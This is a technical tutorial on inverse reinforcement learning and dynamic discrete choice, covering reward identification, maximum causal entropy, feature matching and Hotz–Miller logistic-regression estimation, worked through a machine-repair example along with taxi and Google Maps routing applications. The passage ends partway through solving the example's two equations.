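# Estimating reward functions from observed state transitions by regression

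## What is observed, what a reward function is, and what links them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent, such as a person, animal, firm or computer program, is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there, so that its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect as much reward as possible over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns it. Economists study nearly the same problem as IRL under the name dynamic discrete choice, mostly to predict how people would act if a tax or price changed.

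Three fields came to the problem separately. In control engineering, Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked which performance indices make a given control law optimal. He fully solved the problem for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, tried the idea on mathematical models of human operators, with inconclusive results. In economics, Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, and used ten years of engine replacements to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed optimal behaviour and noted that many different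 rewards fit it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and machine-learning branches and find that they have converged on almost the same equations.

### A table without a reward column

The data is a table of transitions. Each row is a triple (s, a, s') of a state, the action the agent took in it, and the state that followed.

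A small example will serve from here on. A machine is either good or worn, and at each step its operator, the agent, either runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine wears it out half the time. Running a worn machine leaves it worn. Repair always gives a good machine, whatever the state before. The agent runs a good machine 80% of the time and a worn one 25% of the time. A log of 2,300 steps would, on average, look like this:

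| State | Action | Next state | Number of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | good | 600 |
| good | run | worn | 600 |
| good | repair | good | 300 |
| worn | run | worn | 200 |
| worn | repair | good | 600 |

Simple counting recovers a good deal. Of the 1,200 rows in which the agent ran a good machine, half end in a worn one, and that gives the dynamics. Of the 1,500 rows that start with a good machine, 1,200 show it running, and that gives the agent's policy, its probability of taking each action in each state. No amount of counting gives the value of an hour's production or the cost of a repair. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which starts from data in exactly this format, states the position in the same terms: the transitions identify the dynamics but not the reward. ("Identify" here means to fix uniquely, given unlimited data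 and the stated assumptions.)

Things would be much easier with one more column. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the contrast: a reinforcement learner receives rows of the form (s, a, r, s'), with the reward r included, while the observer in IRL sees only states and actions. With r in the table, estimating the reward function is an ordinary regression. The analyst picks some measured properties of each row, called features and written φ, and finds the weights w that make the sum of squared errors

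Σᵢ (rᵢ − w·φᵢ)²

as small as possible. If Φ is the matrix with one row of features per transition, and no feature is an exact combination of the others, the solution is w = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr. This calculation needs no theory of the agent. It makes no difference whether the agent was clever, careless or choosing at random, so long as it tried enough different things, and the analyst need not know how far ahead it was looking.

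Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and a diary of every repair, but no operating costs and no record of unexpected breakdowns. Rust remarks that with cost data he could have estimated the ordinary maintenance part of the cost function directly by nonlinear regression. Even complete cost records would have left something out, because the cost function also had to include Zurcher's own sense of what a breakdown costs in lost customer goodwill. Since a reward function can contain items that nobody could have logged, the dependent variable of the regression has to come from the only other evidence in the table, the agent's choices.

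### Policies, discounting and value

Inferring rewards from choices requires a model of how rewards lead to choices. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics P(s' | s, a), a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the rows of the table can be in any order, and an analyst can split long trajectories into single transitions.

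The agent follows a policy π(a | s), which economists call conditional choice probabilities because they use "policy" to mean government policy. A reward t steps away is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. The machine example uses γ = 0.5, which discounts the future heavily but keeps the arithmetic short. With this value, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

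The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

The Q-function does the same for a state and a first action, after which the agent goes back to its policy:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) V^π(s').

Since V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions the policy takes, the two definitions close into a recursion, the Bellman equation. For a good machine that the agent runs, it reads

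Q(good, run) = r(good, run) + 0.5 × [½ V(good) + ½ V(worn)].

The best achievable value obeys a version with a maximum in place of the average:

V\*(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) V\*(s') ],

and Q\*(s, a) is the quantity in the brackets. V\* stands on both sides, which looks circular, but the equation has exactly one solution. Put any two guesses for V\* into the right-hand side, and the results differ by at most γ times as much as the guesses did. Repeating the step from any starting point therefore closes in on the answer. With γ = 0.5 the error at least halves every round; with γ = 0.99 the guarantee is only that it halves in about 69 rounds, and this is one reason why methods that re-solve the equation for every candidate reward can be slow.

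The same equation also runs backwards. Rearranged, it gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) V(s').

If we could obtain Q and V from the agent's choices, we could get the reward by subtraction, using the observed next states to estimate the average on the right.

### What the reward may depend on

Reward functions take three forms in the literature: R(s) assigns a number to each state, R(s, a) to each state and action, and R(s, a, s') to each complete transition. R(s) can express the machine operator's preference for good machines over worn ones, but not the cost of a repair itself. R(s, a), which has four entries here, can express that cost. R(s, a, s') can also penalize the event of a good machine wearing out.

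Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for fixed dynamics the most detailed form adds nothing. One can replace R(s, a, s') by its average over next states,

R(s, a) = Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) R(s, a, s'),

and every policy keeps its value. The catch is in "fixed". Suppose the operator loses 4 whenever a good machine wears out. Running a good machine wears it half the time, so the averaged reward for running it includes −2. Now a better lubricant cuts the chance of wear to one in ten. The loss per event is still 4, but the averaged figure ought to be −0.4, and an analyst who carries the old −2 over to the new conditions will expect far too many repairs. Most of what follows uses r(s, a), which is enough to explain choices under the dynamics that produced them.

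A table of separate numbers is practical for two states and hopeless for two million. The usual economy is a linear reward,

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a) = w·φ(s, a),

in which the analyst chooses the features and the data have to supply only the k weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this the working assumption of an early and influential method, with driving as their example of a task whose goals are hard to trade off by hand. "Linear" refers to the weights. The features themselves can be as curved as one likes: the square of a bus's mileage is a perfectly good feature. At the other extreme, giving each state-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, turns the linear form back into the full table. For the machine that means four weights.

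### From rewards to choices

A behavioural model is a rule by which a reward function produces a policy. Skalse and Abate find that most IRL algorithms assume one of three such models, but real agents may follow none of them.

The oldest link is exact optimality, which means the agent takes only actions with the highest Q\*(s, a) and may split its choices in any proportion when several tie. Most real data fit this assumption poorly. In Rust's first model, the state of a bus is just its odometer reading, and the optimal plan is to replace the engine once it reaches a fixed mileage. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300. No single threshold fits that range, so the observed record has probability zero under the model. The same problem arises with the machine's operator, which sometimes runs the machine and sometimes repairs it in both states. Exact optimality would require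 the two actions to tie in both states, and because ties allow any proportion, the figures 80% and 25% would carry no information about the reward.

Boltzmann-rational choice softens the rule. The agent picks actions with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_{a'} exp(β Q\*(s, a')),

a formula known as softmax, where a larger β means fewer lapses. Better actions are more likely, but the agent takes every action some of the time, and the proportions now carry information about how much better one action is than another. There is an oddity in it. Q\* is the value of an action followed by perfect play, yet the agent will be just as error-prone at the next step as at this one. It plans as if its present lapse were its last.

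Maximum causal entropy removes the oddity by putting the randomness into the objective. The agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ],

where H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of its choice in state s. Entropy is zero when the agent always does the same thing and greatest when it chooses uniformly. A small α brings the policy close to exact optimality, and a very large one makes it nearly uniform. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

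The solution is short enough to derive. Set α = 1 and look at one state, writing Q(a) for the value of each action with all its consequences. The agent picks probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) − Σ π(a) log π(a), subject to their adding up to 1. At the best choice, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, and this happens only when Q(a) − log π(a) is the same number for every action. Call that number V. Then π(a) = exp(Q(a) − V), and because the probabilities sum to 1, V = log Σ exp Q(a). Putting the future back in gives the soft Bellman equation:

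V(s) = log Σ_a exp[ r(s, a) + γ E V(s') ],

where E V(s') is the average of V over the next states that may follow s and a. The expression in brackets is the soft Q-function, and the policy is π(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)]. The log-sum behaves like a blurred maximum. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time and the state is worth 1.31, where the ordinary maximum would be 1. The extra 0.31 is what the freedom to mix is worth to such an agent, net of the reward it gives up by sometimes taking the worse action.

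Setting α to 1 loses no generality, because dividing r and α by the same number does not change the policy. The fitted reward is then in units of the agent's randomness, and converting it to dollars requires outside information. Rust used the company's figures for the cost of replacing an engine, about $9,500 on the newer buses, to identify further parameters of the cost function.

The formula for the policy also supplies a substitute for the missing reward column. Taking logs and subtracting,

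log[ π(a | s) / π(a' | s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a').

The left side is calculated by counting rows in the data. The right side combines the reward with future value. Because only differences between actions appear, a change in the reward that shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount does not change behaviour, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. Many rewards therefore fit the same data.

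### Two readings of the same randomness

Economists derived the soft Bellman equation without mentioning entropy. The usual way to account for the scatter in Zurcher's engine replacements would have been to add an error term to the optimal decision. Rust rejected this as inconsistent, because the agent would optimise in the theory but depart from the optimum at random in the statistical model. He instead treated the error as part of the state that the agent sees but the statistician does not. For example, Zurcher may have known things about an engine that its odometer did not show.

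The reward for action a becomes r(s, a) + ε(a), with a fresh set of shocks ε at every step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) presents the economists' model in this form for machine learning readers. The agent sees the shocks and takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so its choice is not random once the shocks are known. An observer who cannot see the shocks can only assign each action a probability, which depends on how the shocks are distributed. The standard assumption is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent chooses action a is exactly the softmax formula, and the expected maximum of Q(s, a) + ε(a) is log Σ exp Q(s, a) plus a constant, about 0.577. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the algebra and shows that centring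 the shocks on zero removes the constant, leaving the same equation as maximum causal entropy.

The coincidence arises because an agent that rarely takes an action takes it only when the shock in its favour is large. With Gumbel shocks, the average shock attached to an action when the agent chooses it is −log π(a | s). Our operator repairs a good machine 20% of the time, so the average shock is log 5, or 1.61, when it repairs a good machine and 0.22 when it runs one. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 0.50, which is exactly the entropy of an 80–20 choice. The entropy term that one field interprets as a taste for variety is therefore the average shock that the other interprets as the value of private reasons.

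Both explanations have weaknesses. The shock model assumes that shocks at one step affect the next only through the recorded state, which Rust himself called a strong assumption. A rattle that Zurcher hears in March and again in April violates it. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should care how random their own policy is. They mention an account in which entropy represents the cost of gathering information, but it covers only one-off choices. Skalse and Abate offer a different defence of entropy, that an agent which knows it makes mistakes will avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. Their example is a traveller who takes the slower direct train because the faster route depends on catching every connection.

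The shock and entropy explanations give identical probabilities for every row of the table, so transitions cannot show which is right. The explanations differ in what the fitted reward r leaves out. In 300 rows, the operator repaired a machine that was in good order. If shocks explain these repairs, the operator had a reason each time, perhaps a free afternoon or a spare part about to expire, and r records only the part of its motives that depends on the state and the action. If the operator has a taste for entropy, no particular repair had a reason of its own. If the operator is Boltzmann-rational, it made a mistake whenever it took the action with the lower Q-value.

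## Linear reward functions fitted by matching feature totals

With a linear reward, comparing policies comes down to arithmetic on a few numbers. Put r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) into the definition of value. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the expectation:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]
= w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature totals, known in the literature as feature expectations. Each total is the expected discounted sum of one feature as the agent follows the policy. The totals depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on w, so an analyst can compute them once and use them to value the policy under any weights.

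In the machine example, suppose one feature equals 1 when the operator runs a good machine, another equals 1 when the operator runs a worn one, and both equal 0 for a repair. Starting from a good machine, with γ = 0.5, the expected discounted visits are 1.63 to the good state and 0.37 to the worn one. The operator runs the machine in 80% of visits to the good state and 25% of visits to the worn state, so the feature totals are 1.30 and 0.09. With weights of 2 and −1, the policy's value would be 2 × 1.30 − 0.09 = 2.51.

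An analyst with whole trajectories can estimate the feature totals by averaging over them. An analyst with only a shuffled table of transitions can also estimate the totals if the starting state is known, because that state, the policy and the dynamics determine how often each state is visited.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell began elsewhere. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they asked which rewards make an observed policy optimal. Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and the agent always takes the same action in a given state; call that action a₁. The immediate reward is then the same whatever the agent does, so a₁ is optimal exactly when it leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those of any other action a:

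Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a₁) V(s') ≥ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) V(s').

The values are themselves linear in the reward. If P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, then V = R + γP₁V, and so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Substituting this leaves one linear inequality for each state and each rejected action:

[P₁(s) − P_a(s)] (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where P₁(s) and P_a(s) are the rows of probabilities for state s.

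*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) points out that a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities. Like any other constant reward, it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the solutions. Their linear programme maximises the gap between the chosen action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The size of each reward is capped at R_max. For example, a second, very cautious operator might repair the machine at every step. Both inequalities for this operator reduce to R(good) ≥ R(worn), and the summed gap is 1.5 × [R(good) − R(worn)]. If λ is below 1.5, the programme returns R_max for a good machine and −R_max for a worn one. If λ is above 1.5, it returns zero for both.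 The operator's behaviour shows which state is better, but the sizes of the rewards depend entirely on the analyst's choice of λ and R_max.

Komanduru and Honorio proposed a variant that excludes the zero solution by requiring the left side of every inequality to be at least 1. It minimises the sum of absolute rewards. When such a reward exists, the number of samples needed for their guarantee grows roughly with the square of the number of states. However, such a reward may not exist. For example, if an operator runs good machines and repairs worn ones, the inequality in the good state requires a worn machine to be worth at least as much as a good one, and the inequality in the worn state requires the reverse. Only constant rewards satisfy both, because a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent what running the machine earns.

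In large state spaces, there are too many inequalities to write down. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the usual remedy is to sample some of them, use a linear reward, and penalise violations instead of forbidding them.

### Matching the totals

Abbeel and Ng gave up on recovering the reward and looked for a policy that does as well as the agent under whatever reward the agent has. Write μ_E for the agent's feature totals and scale the weights so that their length ‖w‖ is at most 1. Then for any policy π

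|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖.

A policy whose feature totals are within ε of the agent's therefore earns a value within ε of the agent's. Because this holds for every w, matching the totals does not help identify w. Similarly, two shopping baskets with the same contents cost the same at any prices, so comparing them does not reveal the prices.

The search for such a policy goes as follows.

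1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the agent beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for those weights, add its totals to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the calculation a support vector machine uses to find the widest gap between two groups of points, here the agent's totals and the policies' totals. When the search stops, some mixture of the policies found has totals within ε of the agent's. To follow a mixture, the learner picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it.

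In the machine example, a learner can match the operator's feature totals without behaving like the operator. The learner could choose once among three plans: run the machine when it is good and repair it when it is worn (with probability 70%), always run it (14%), or always repair it (16%). Its totals would then be 1.30 and 0.09, exactly the operator's, but it would follow the chosen plan throughout, whereas the operator varies its choices from step to step. The weights from the last round of the search give only the direction in which the learner's totals still fell furthest short of the operator's, so they don't estimate the operator's reward either.

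Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of features k, and that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories suffice for success with probability 1 − δ. The number of states appears in neither bound. For ten features, a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 12,000 trajectories. If the features miss part of the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in any state.

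### Margins and imperfect agents

The margin in step 2 can also serve as a criterion for choosing the reward, as in maximum margin planning (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006). This method looks for weights that give the demonstrated behaviour a higher total reward than every alternative, with a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. Zero weights fail this test because they give every behaviour the same total reward. The method also takes little compute, because it needs only an ordinary planner that finds the best path.

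It works less well when the agent is imperfect. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. The operator is an example. Value is linear in the totals, so for any weights at least one of the three rigid plans is optimal. The operator's totals lie strictly inside the triangle whose corners are the totals of those plans, so under any nonzero weights some plan earns strictly more than the operator, which leaves no margin. An implementation can allow violations with a penalty, but then the fitted weights depend partly on the size of the penalty.

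### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues also matched feature totals, but among the behaviours that match, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which has no preferences beyond those the totals require. Their 2008 model gives each path a probability proportional to exp(w·f), where f is the path's feature totals. The model is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. For random outcomes they used an approximation that in effect averages exp V over the next states and then takes the logarithm, whereas the soft Bellman equation averages V itself. An even chance of a next state worth 0 or 4 then counts as 3.3 instead of 2, as though the agent could partly control the outcome. The causal version, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published in 2010, removes this overvaluation.

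The causal problem is to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ H(π(· | sₜ)) ] subject to μ(π) = μ_E.

Attach a multiplier to each feature's constraint and collect the multipliers in a vector w:

L(π, w) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ H(π(· | sₜ)) ] + w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

For a given w, the term w·μ_E is constant, so the rest of the objective is the entropy objective from the previous section with w·φ as the reward. The soft Bellman equation and softmax choice therefore give its solution. The reward is linear because the constraints are on feature totals and each weight is the Lagrange multiplier for its constraint, so linearity doesn't have to be assumed.

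It remains to find w. Let J(w) be the highest value of the entropy objective for weights w, and π_w the policy that attains it. The right weights minimise

J(w) − w·μ_E.

A small change in w changes J at the rate μ(π_w). The policy changes too, but since π_w is already the best policy for w, this has no first-order effect. The slope is thus μ(π_w) − μ_E, and a step downhill is

w ← w + η (μ_E − μ(π_w)),

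where η is a step size. Each weight rises if the agent collects more of its feature than the model predicts and falls if it collects less. The function has no false minima, because J is a maximum of functions that are linear in w, and this makes it convex.

The same update climbs the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded actions. Take a task of T steps without discounting, in which every action has a certain outcome. The log-probability of one action is Q − V, or

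w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

When these are added up along a trajectory, the values cancel in pairs, leaving the trajectory's feature totals times w, minus V(s₁). The average of this sum over trajectories is the function above with its sign reversed, so the average's gradient is the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones.

When outcomes are random, each step leaves a remainder, the difference between the value of the state that followed and the value the agent could expect. The remainders average to zero in unlimited data but not in a finite log, where maximizing the likelihood and matching feature totals can give different weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the likelihood can also lose its convexity in this case, while the matching problem stays convex.

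### The loop and what it costs

Each update of the weights w takes three calculations. The first solves the soft Bellman equation for the current w to get a policy. The second finds the expected visits by propagating probability from the initial state through that policy and the dynamics. The third multiplies these visits by the features and compares the result with μ_E.

In the machine example, both weights start at zero, so the model takes each action half the time. Its totals are 0.86 for running a good machine and 0.14 for running a worn one. The observed totals are 1.30 and 0.09, so a step with η = 1 moves the weights to 0.45 and −0.05. Further steps bring them to 1.72 and −0.44, where the model runs good machines 80% of the time and worn ones 25% of the time, as the operator does. The choice of features set the reward for a repair to zero, so these weights are the rewards for running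 a good machine and a worn one relative to a repair.

Solving the Bellman equation takes most of the computation. If any state can follow any other, one sweep through the equation takes on the order of |A||S|² arithmetic operations, as Rawat and Rust note. A small problem with a thousand states and ten actions therefore needs ten million operations per sweep. With a few hundred sweeps per solution and a few hundred updates of w, the total is about a trillion. Estimators that get future values from the agent's choice frequencies avoid solving the equation repeatedly.

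Without discounting, the equation may have no finite solution. Suppose every junction in a road network offers two ways on, and each has a penalty of less than log 2, about 0.69. The number of paths then doubles at each step while the weight of each path falls by less than half, so the sum over all paths diverges.

### When the features determine the weights

Matching fixes the policy, but different weights may lead to the same policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the exact condition in terms of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J(w), which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. With the entropy weight α at 1, it is

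H(w) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ)ᵀ ].

Here A(s, a) is a vector with one entry per feature. Each entry is the expected total of that feature from then on if the agent takes a in s, minus the average of that total for the state. Two weight vectors w and w' produce the same behaviour if and only if w − w' lies in the kernel of H(w), that is, H(w)(w − w') = 0. This means that the agent's choices cannot change the total of the feature combination given by w − w'. The kernel is the same at every w, so finding it does not require knowing the true weights.

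Suppose the analyst adds a third feature to the machine, equal to 1 for a repair. Exactly one of the three features now equals 1 at every step, so their discounted totals add up to 2 whatever the operator does, and adding 5 to all three weights doesn't change behaviour. With the two original features, the kernel contains only zero, and 1.72 and −0.44 are the only weights that fit. Most reward changes that don't change behaviour are cases of potential shaping, which a later section covers.

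When the kernel is empty apart from zero, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n in the number of trajectories n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many trajectories. The excess error in the predicted distribution over trajectories, which they measure by Kullback–Leibler divergence, also falls as 1/n, whereas earlier guarantees for IRL gave only 1/√n. The proof assumes

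- independent trajectories of a fixed length and known dynamics,
- bounded features and weights, and an entropy term in the agent's objective,
- a sample that is large enough, where "large enough" grows as the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue shrinks.

The convergence rate holds even if the agent rarely visits some states or the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the best-fitting weights, which may not be anyone's actual weights. When the model is right and outcomes are certain, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

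The theorem uses the Hessian to measure error in the weights, so errors in directions that barely affect behaviour add little to the total. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, the fitted policy can be accurate even if the fit divides the weight between them badly.

### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to model how taxi drivers choose routes. They fitted GPS devices' records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks, to a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The model received each trip's start and destination and had to learn one set of weights for the roads in between. Its 22 features counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by kind. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, it predicted the most likely route for 7,403 others:

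| Model | Predicted routes sharing at least 90% of the distance driven |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 53.0% |

The Boltzmann-rational model assigned the recorded routes a typical probability of 1 in 2,700, against 1 in 940 for maximum entropy. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models treat forks. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch of road, maximum entropy gives each route a third. The Boltzmann-rational model gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others, because it divides probability at each junction regardless of how many good routes each branch leads to.

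The 22 weights are not unique. Every mile has a road type, a speed category and a lane category, so the miles counted under each of the three add up to the length of the trip. Adding one to the weight of every road type and subtracting one from the weight of every speed category therefore leaves every route's total unchanged. The data can show that drivers dislike local roads more than interstates of the same speed and width, but not how much of a mile's total weight comes from its road type.

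Training on more taxi trips would have helped little. For a correct model with deterministic outcomes, estimating d weights from n trajectories lowers the log-probability of a trajectory by d/(2n) on average, according to the standard large-sample formula. With 20 independent directions and about 1,850 training trips, that is 0.005 per trip, while the average log-probability of a trip was −6.85. Trips by the same driver are not independent, so the true loss was probably larger, but the model's errors must have come mainly from its features and its decision rule.

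Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied IRL to a network of 200 million states, using 110 million training trips. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this as the largest published application of IRL. Barnes and colleagues learned a reward instead of a policy because a driving policy differs for every destination, whereas the reward of a road segment can be computed once, stored, and used in a fast shortest-path search.

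To reduce the computation needed for training, they used softmax choice for the first ten steps away from the recorded route and a plain shortest path after that. This trained 70% faster than full maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate. The global driving model had 360 million parameters and still took the equivalent of 1.4 years to train on a single graphics processor. Its recommended route exactly matched the one driven on about 50% of trips, compared with about 43% for Google's hand-tuned travel-time penalties, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which they could test only in selected cities, the relative improvement was 24.1%.

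Barnes and colleagues compared reward functions and algorithms for driving in nine test cities, and most of the gain came from the reward function rather than the algorithm. The hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of routes. With a small linear reward, margin planning matched 42.4% and maximum entropy 45.2%, which supports the concern about noisy demonstrators. Giving each road segment its own weight, which keeps the reward linear with one feature per segment, raised these figures to 48.5% and 49.2%. Adding a neural network to this reward gave the best result, 50.3%.

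The segment weights predicted the driven route more often than the small linear reward did, but they gave the driven routes far less probability. Under the ten-step method, the average negative log-likelihood rose from 3.9 to 26.7. A reward can therefore predict people's favourite route well without accurately describing how they spread over the others.

A segment weight can also correct an error in the map instead of reflecting a preference. In Nottingham, Google's map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, so the baseline sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the fitted model gave the gated segment a large positive reward.

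## Estimating the weights by logistic regression

Maximum causal entropy has to solve the soft Bellman equation again for every new set of weights. When Hotz and Miller (1993) published *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, most economists in the field likewise re-solved the agent's whole problem at every trial value of the parameters. Hotz and Miller argued that the computation this required had confined economists to the simplest models and kept them from trying alternatives. The log already records how the agent behaves in later states, so Hotz and Miller's method takes this behaviour from the data once instead of solving for it. Estimating the weights is then close to an ordinary regression.

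### The Hotz–Miller inversion

Once the analyst has assumed a distribution for the private shocks, the differences between the Q-values in a state determine the choice probabilities there. Hotz and Miller proved that the choice probabilities also determine the differences between the Q-values. With Gumbel shocks, the difference between the Q-values of two actions equals their log-odds.

The inversion also simplifies the value of the next state. Softmax choice means that π = exp(Q − V), so V(s') equals Q(s', a') − log π(a' | s') for every action a'. Averaging over the actions the agent takes gives

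V(s') = Σ_{a'} π(a' | s') [ Q(s', a') − log π(a' | s') ].

This has no maximum and no log-sum. If the policy is known, the Bellman equation is linear, and with a linear reward its solution splits into a part that is proportional to the weights and a part that doesn't involve them:

Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a) + c(s, a).

Here μ(s, a) holds the feature totals counted from state s and action a onwards, and c(s, a) is the discounted entropy of the agent's later choices. Economists would call c the average private shocks that the agent will collect. The two parts have similar recursions:

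μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[ μ(s', a') ]
c(s, a) = γ E[ −log π(a' | s') + c(s', a') ],

where the averages run over the next state and the agent's next action. Neither recursion contains w, so the analyst solves each of them once. Substituting into the log-odds gives

log[ π(a | s) / π(a' | s) ] = w·[ μ(s, a) − μ(s, a') ] + c(s, a) − c(s, a').

This is a logistic regression. The regressors are differences in feature totals, the coefficients are the reward weights w, and the entropy correction is an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. The regression finds the w that makes the recorded actions most probable. Economists call the criterion it maximizes a pseudo-likelihood because it treats the estimated totals as exact. Every local maximum of this criterion is also a global maximum.

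In some problems, the analyst needs choice probabilities only one period ahead. For example, Hotz and Miller applied their method to married couples' choice of contraception, using the National Fertility Survey of 1975. One option was sterilisation, which is irreversible. Because no further choice follows it, its value is easy to write down, and the formula V(s') = Q(s', sterilise) − log π(sterilise | s') then gives the value of any next state.

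The shortcut works for estimation but not always for prediction. Hotz and Miller note that predicting how people would respond to a new regime generally requires solving for their best decisions under that regime, unless other people already behave as these people would under it. When a solution is needed, the analyst computes it once per prediction instead of once per trial value of w.

### The machine in two equations

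In the machine example, the two features are "runs while good" and "runs while worn", and the reward for a repair is zero. The first step is to find the totals for each state. Write m for the expected discounted number of runs while good. From a good machine, the operator's next machine is good 60% of the time and worn 40%. From a worn one, it is good 75% of the time and worn 25%. With γ = 0.5,

m(good) = 0.8 + 0.5 × [0.6 m(good) + 0.4 m(worn)]
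m(worn) = 0 + 0.5 × [0.75 m(good) + 0.25 m(worn)],

which gives 1.302 and 0.558. For runs while worn, the immediate terms are 0 and 0.25, and the solution is 0.093 and 0.326. For the entropy, the immediate terms are 0.500 for an 80–20 choice and 0.562 for a 25–75 choice, and the solution is 1.024 and 1.081.

The second step works out what follows each action. Running a good machine counts as one run now and leads to either state with equal probability, so its first total is 1 + 0.5 × ½ × (1.302 + 0.558) = 1.465. The other entries come from the same calculation:

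| State and action | Runs while good | Runs while worn | Entropy correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, run | 1.465 | 0.105 | 0.526 |
| good, repair | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.512 |
| worn, run | 0.279 | 1.163 | 0.541 |
| worn, repair | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.512 |

Subtracting the repair rows from the run rows gives differences in totals of (0.814, 0.058) for a good machine and (−0.372, 1.116) for a worn one, with corrections of 0.014 and 0.029. The log-odds of running are ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 and ln(0.25/0.75) = −ln 3. Moving the corrections to the right-hand side leaves

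0.814 w₁ + 0.058 w₂ = 1.3863 − 0.0144 = 1.3719
−0.372 w₁ + 1.116 w₂ = −1.0986 − 0.0288 = −1.1274.

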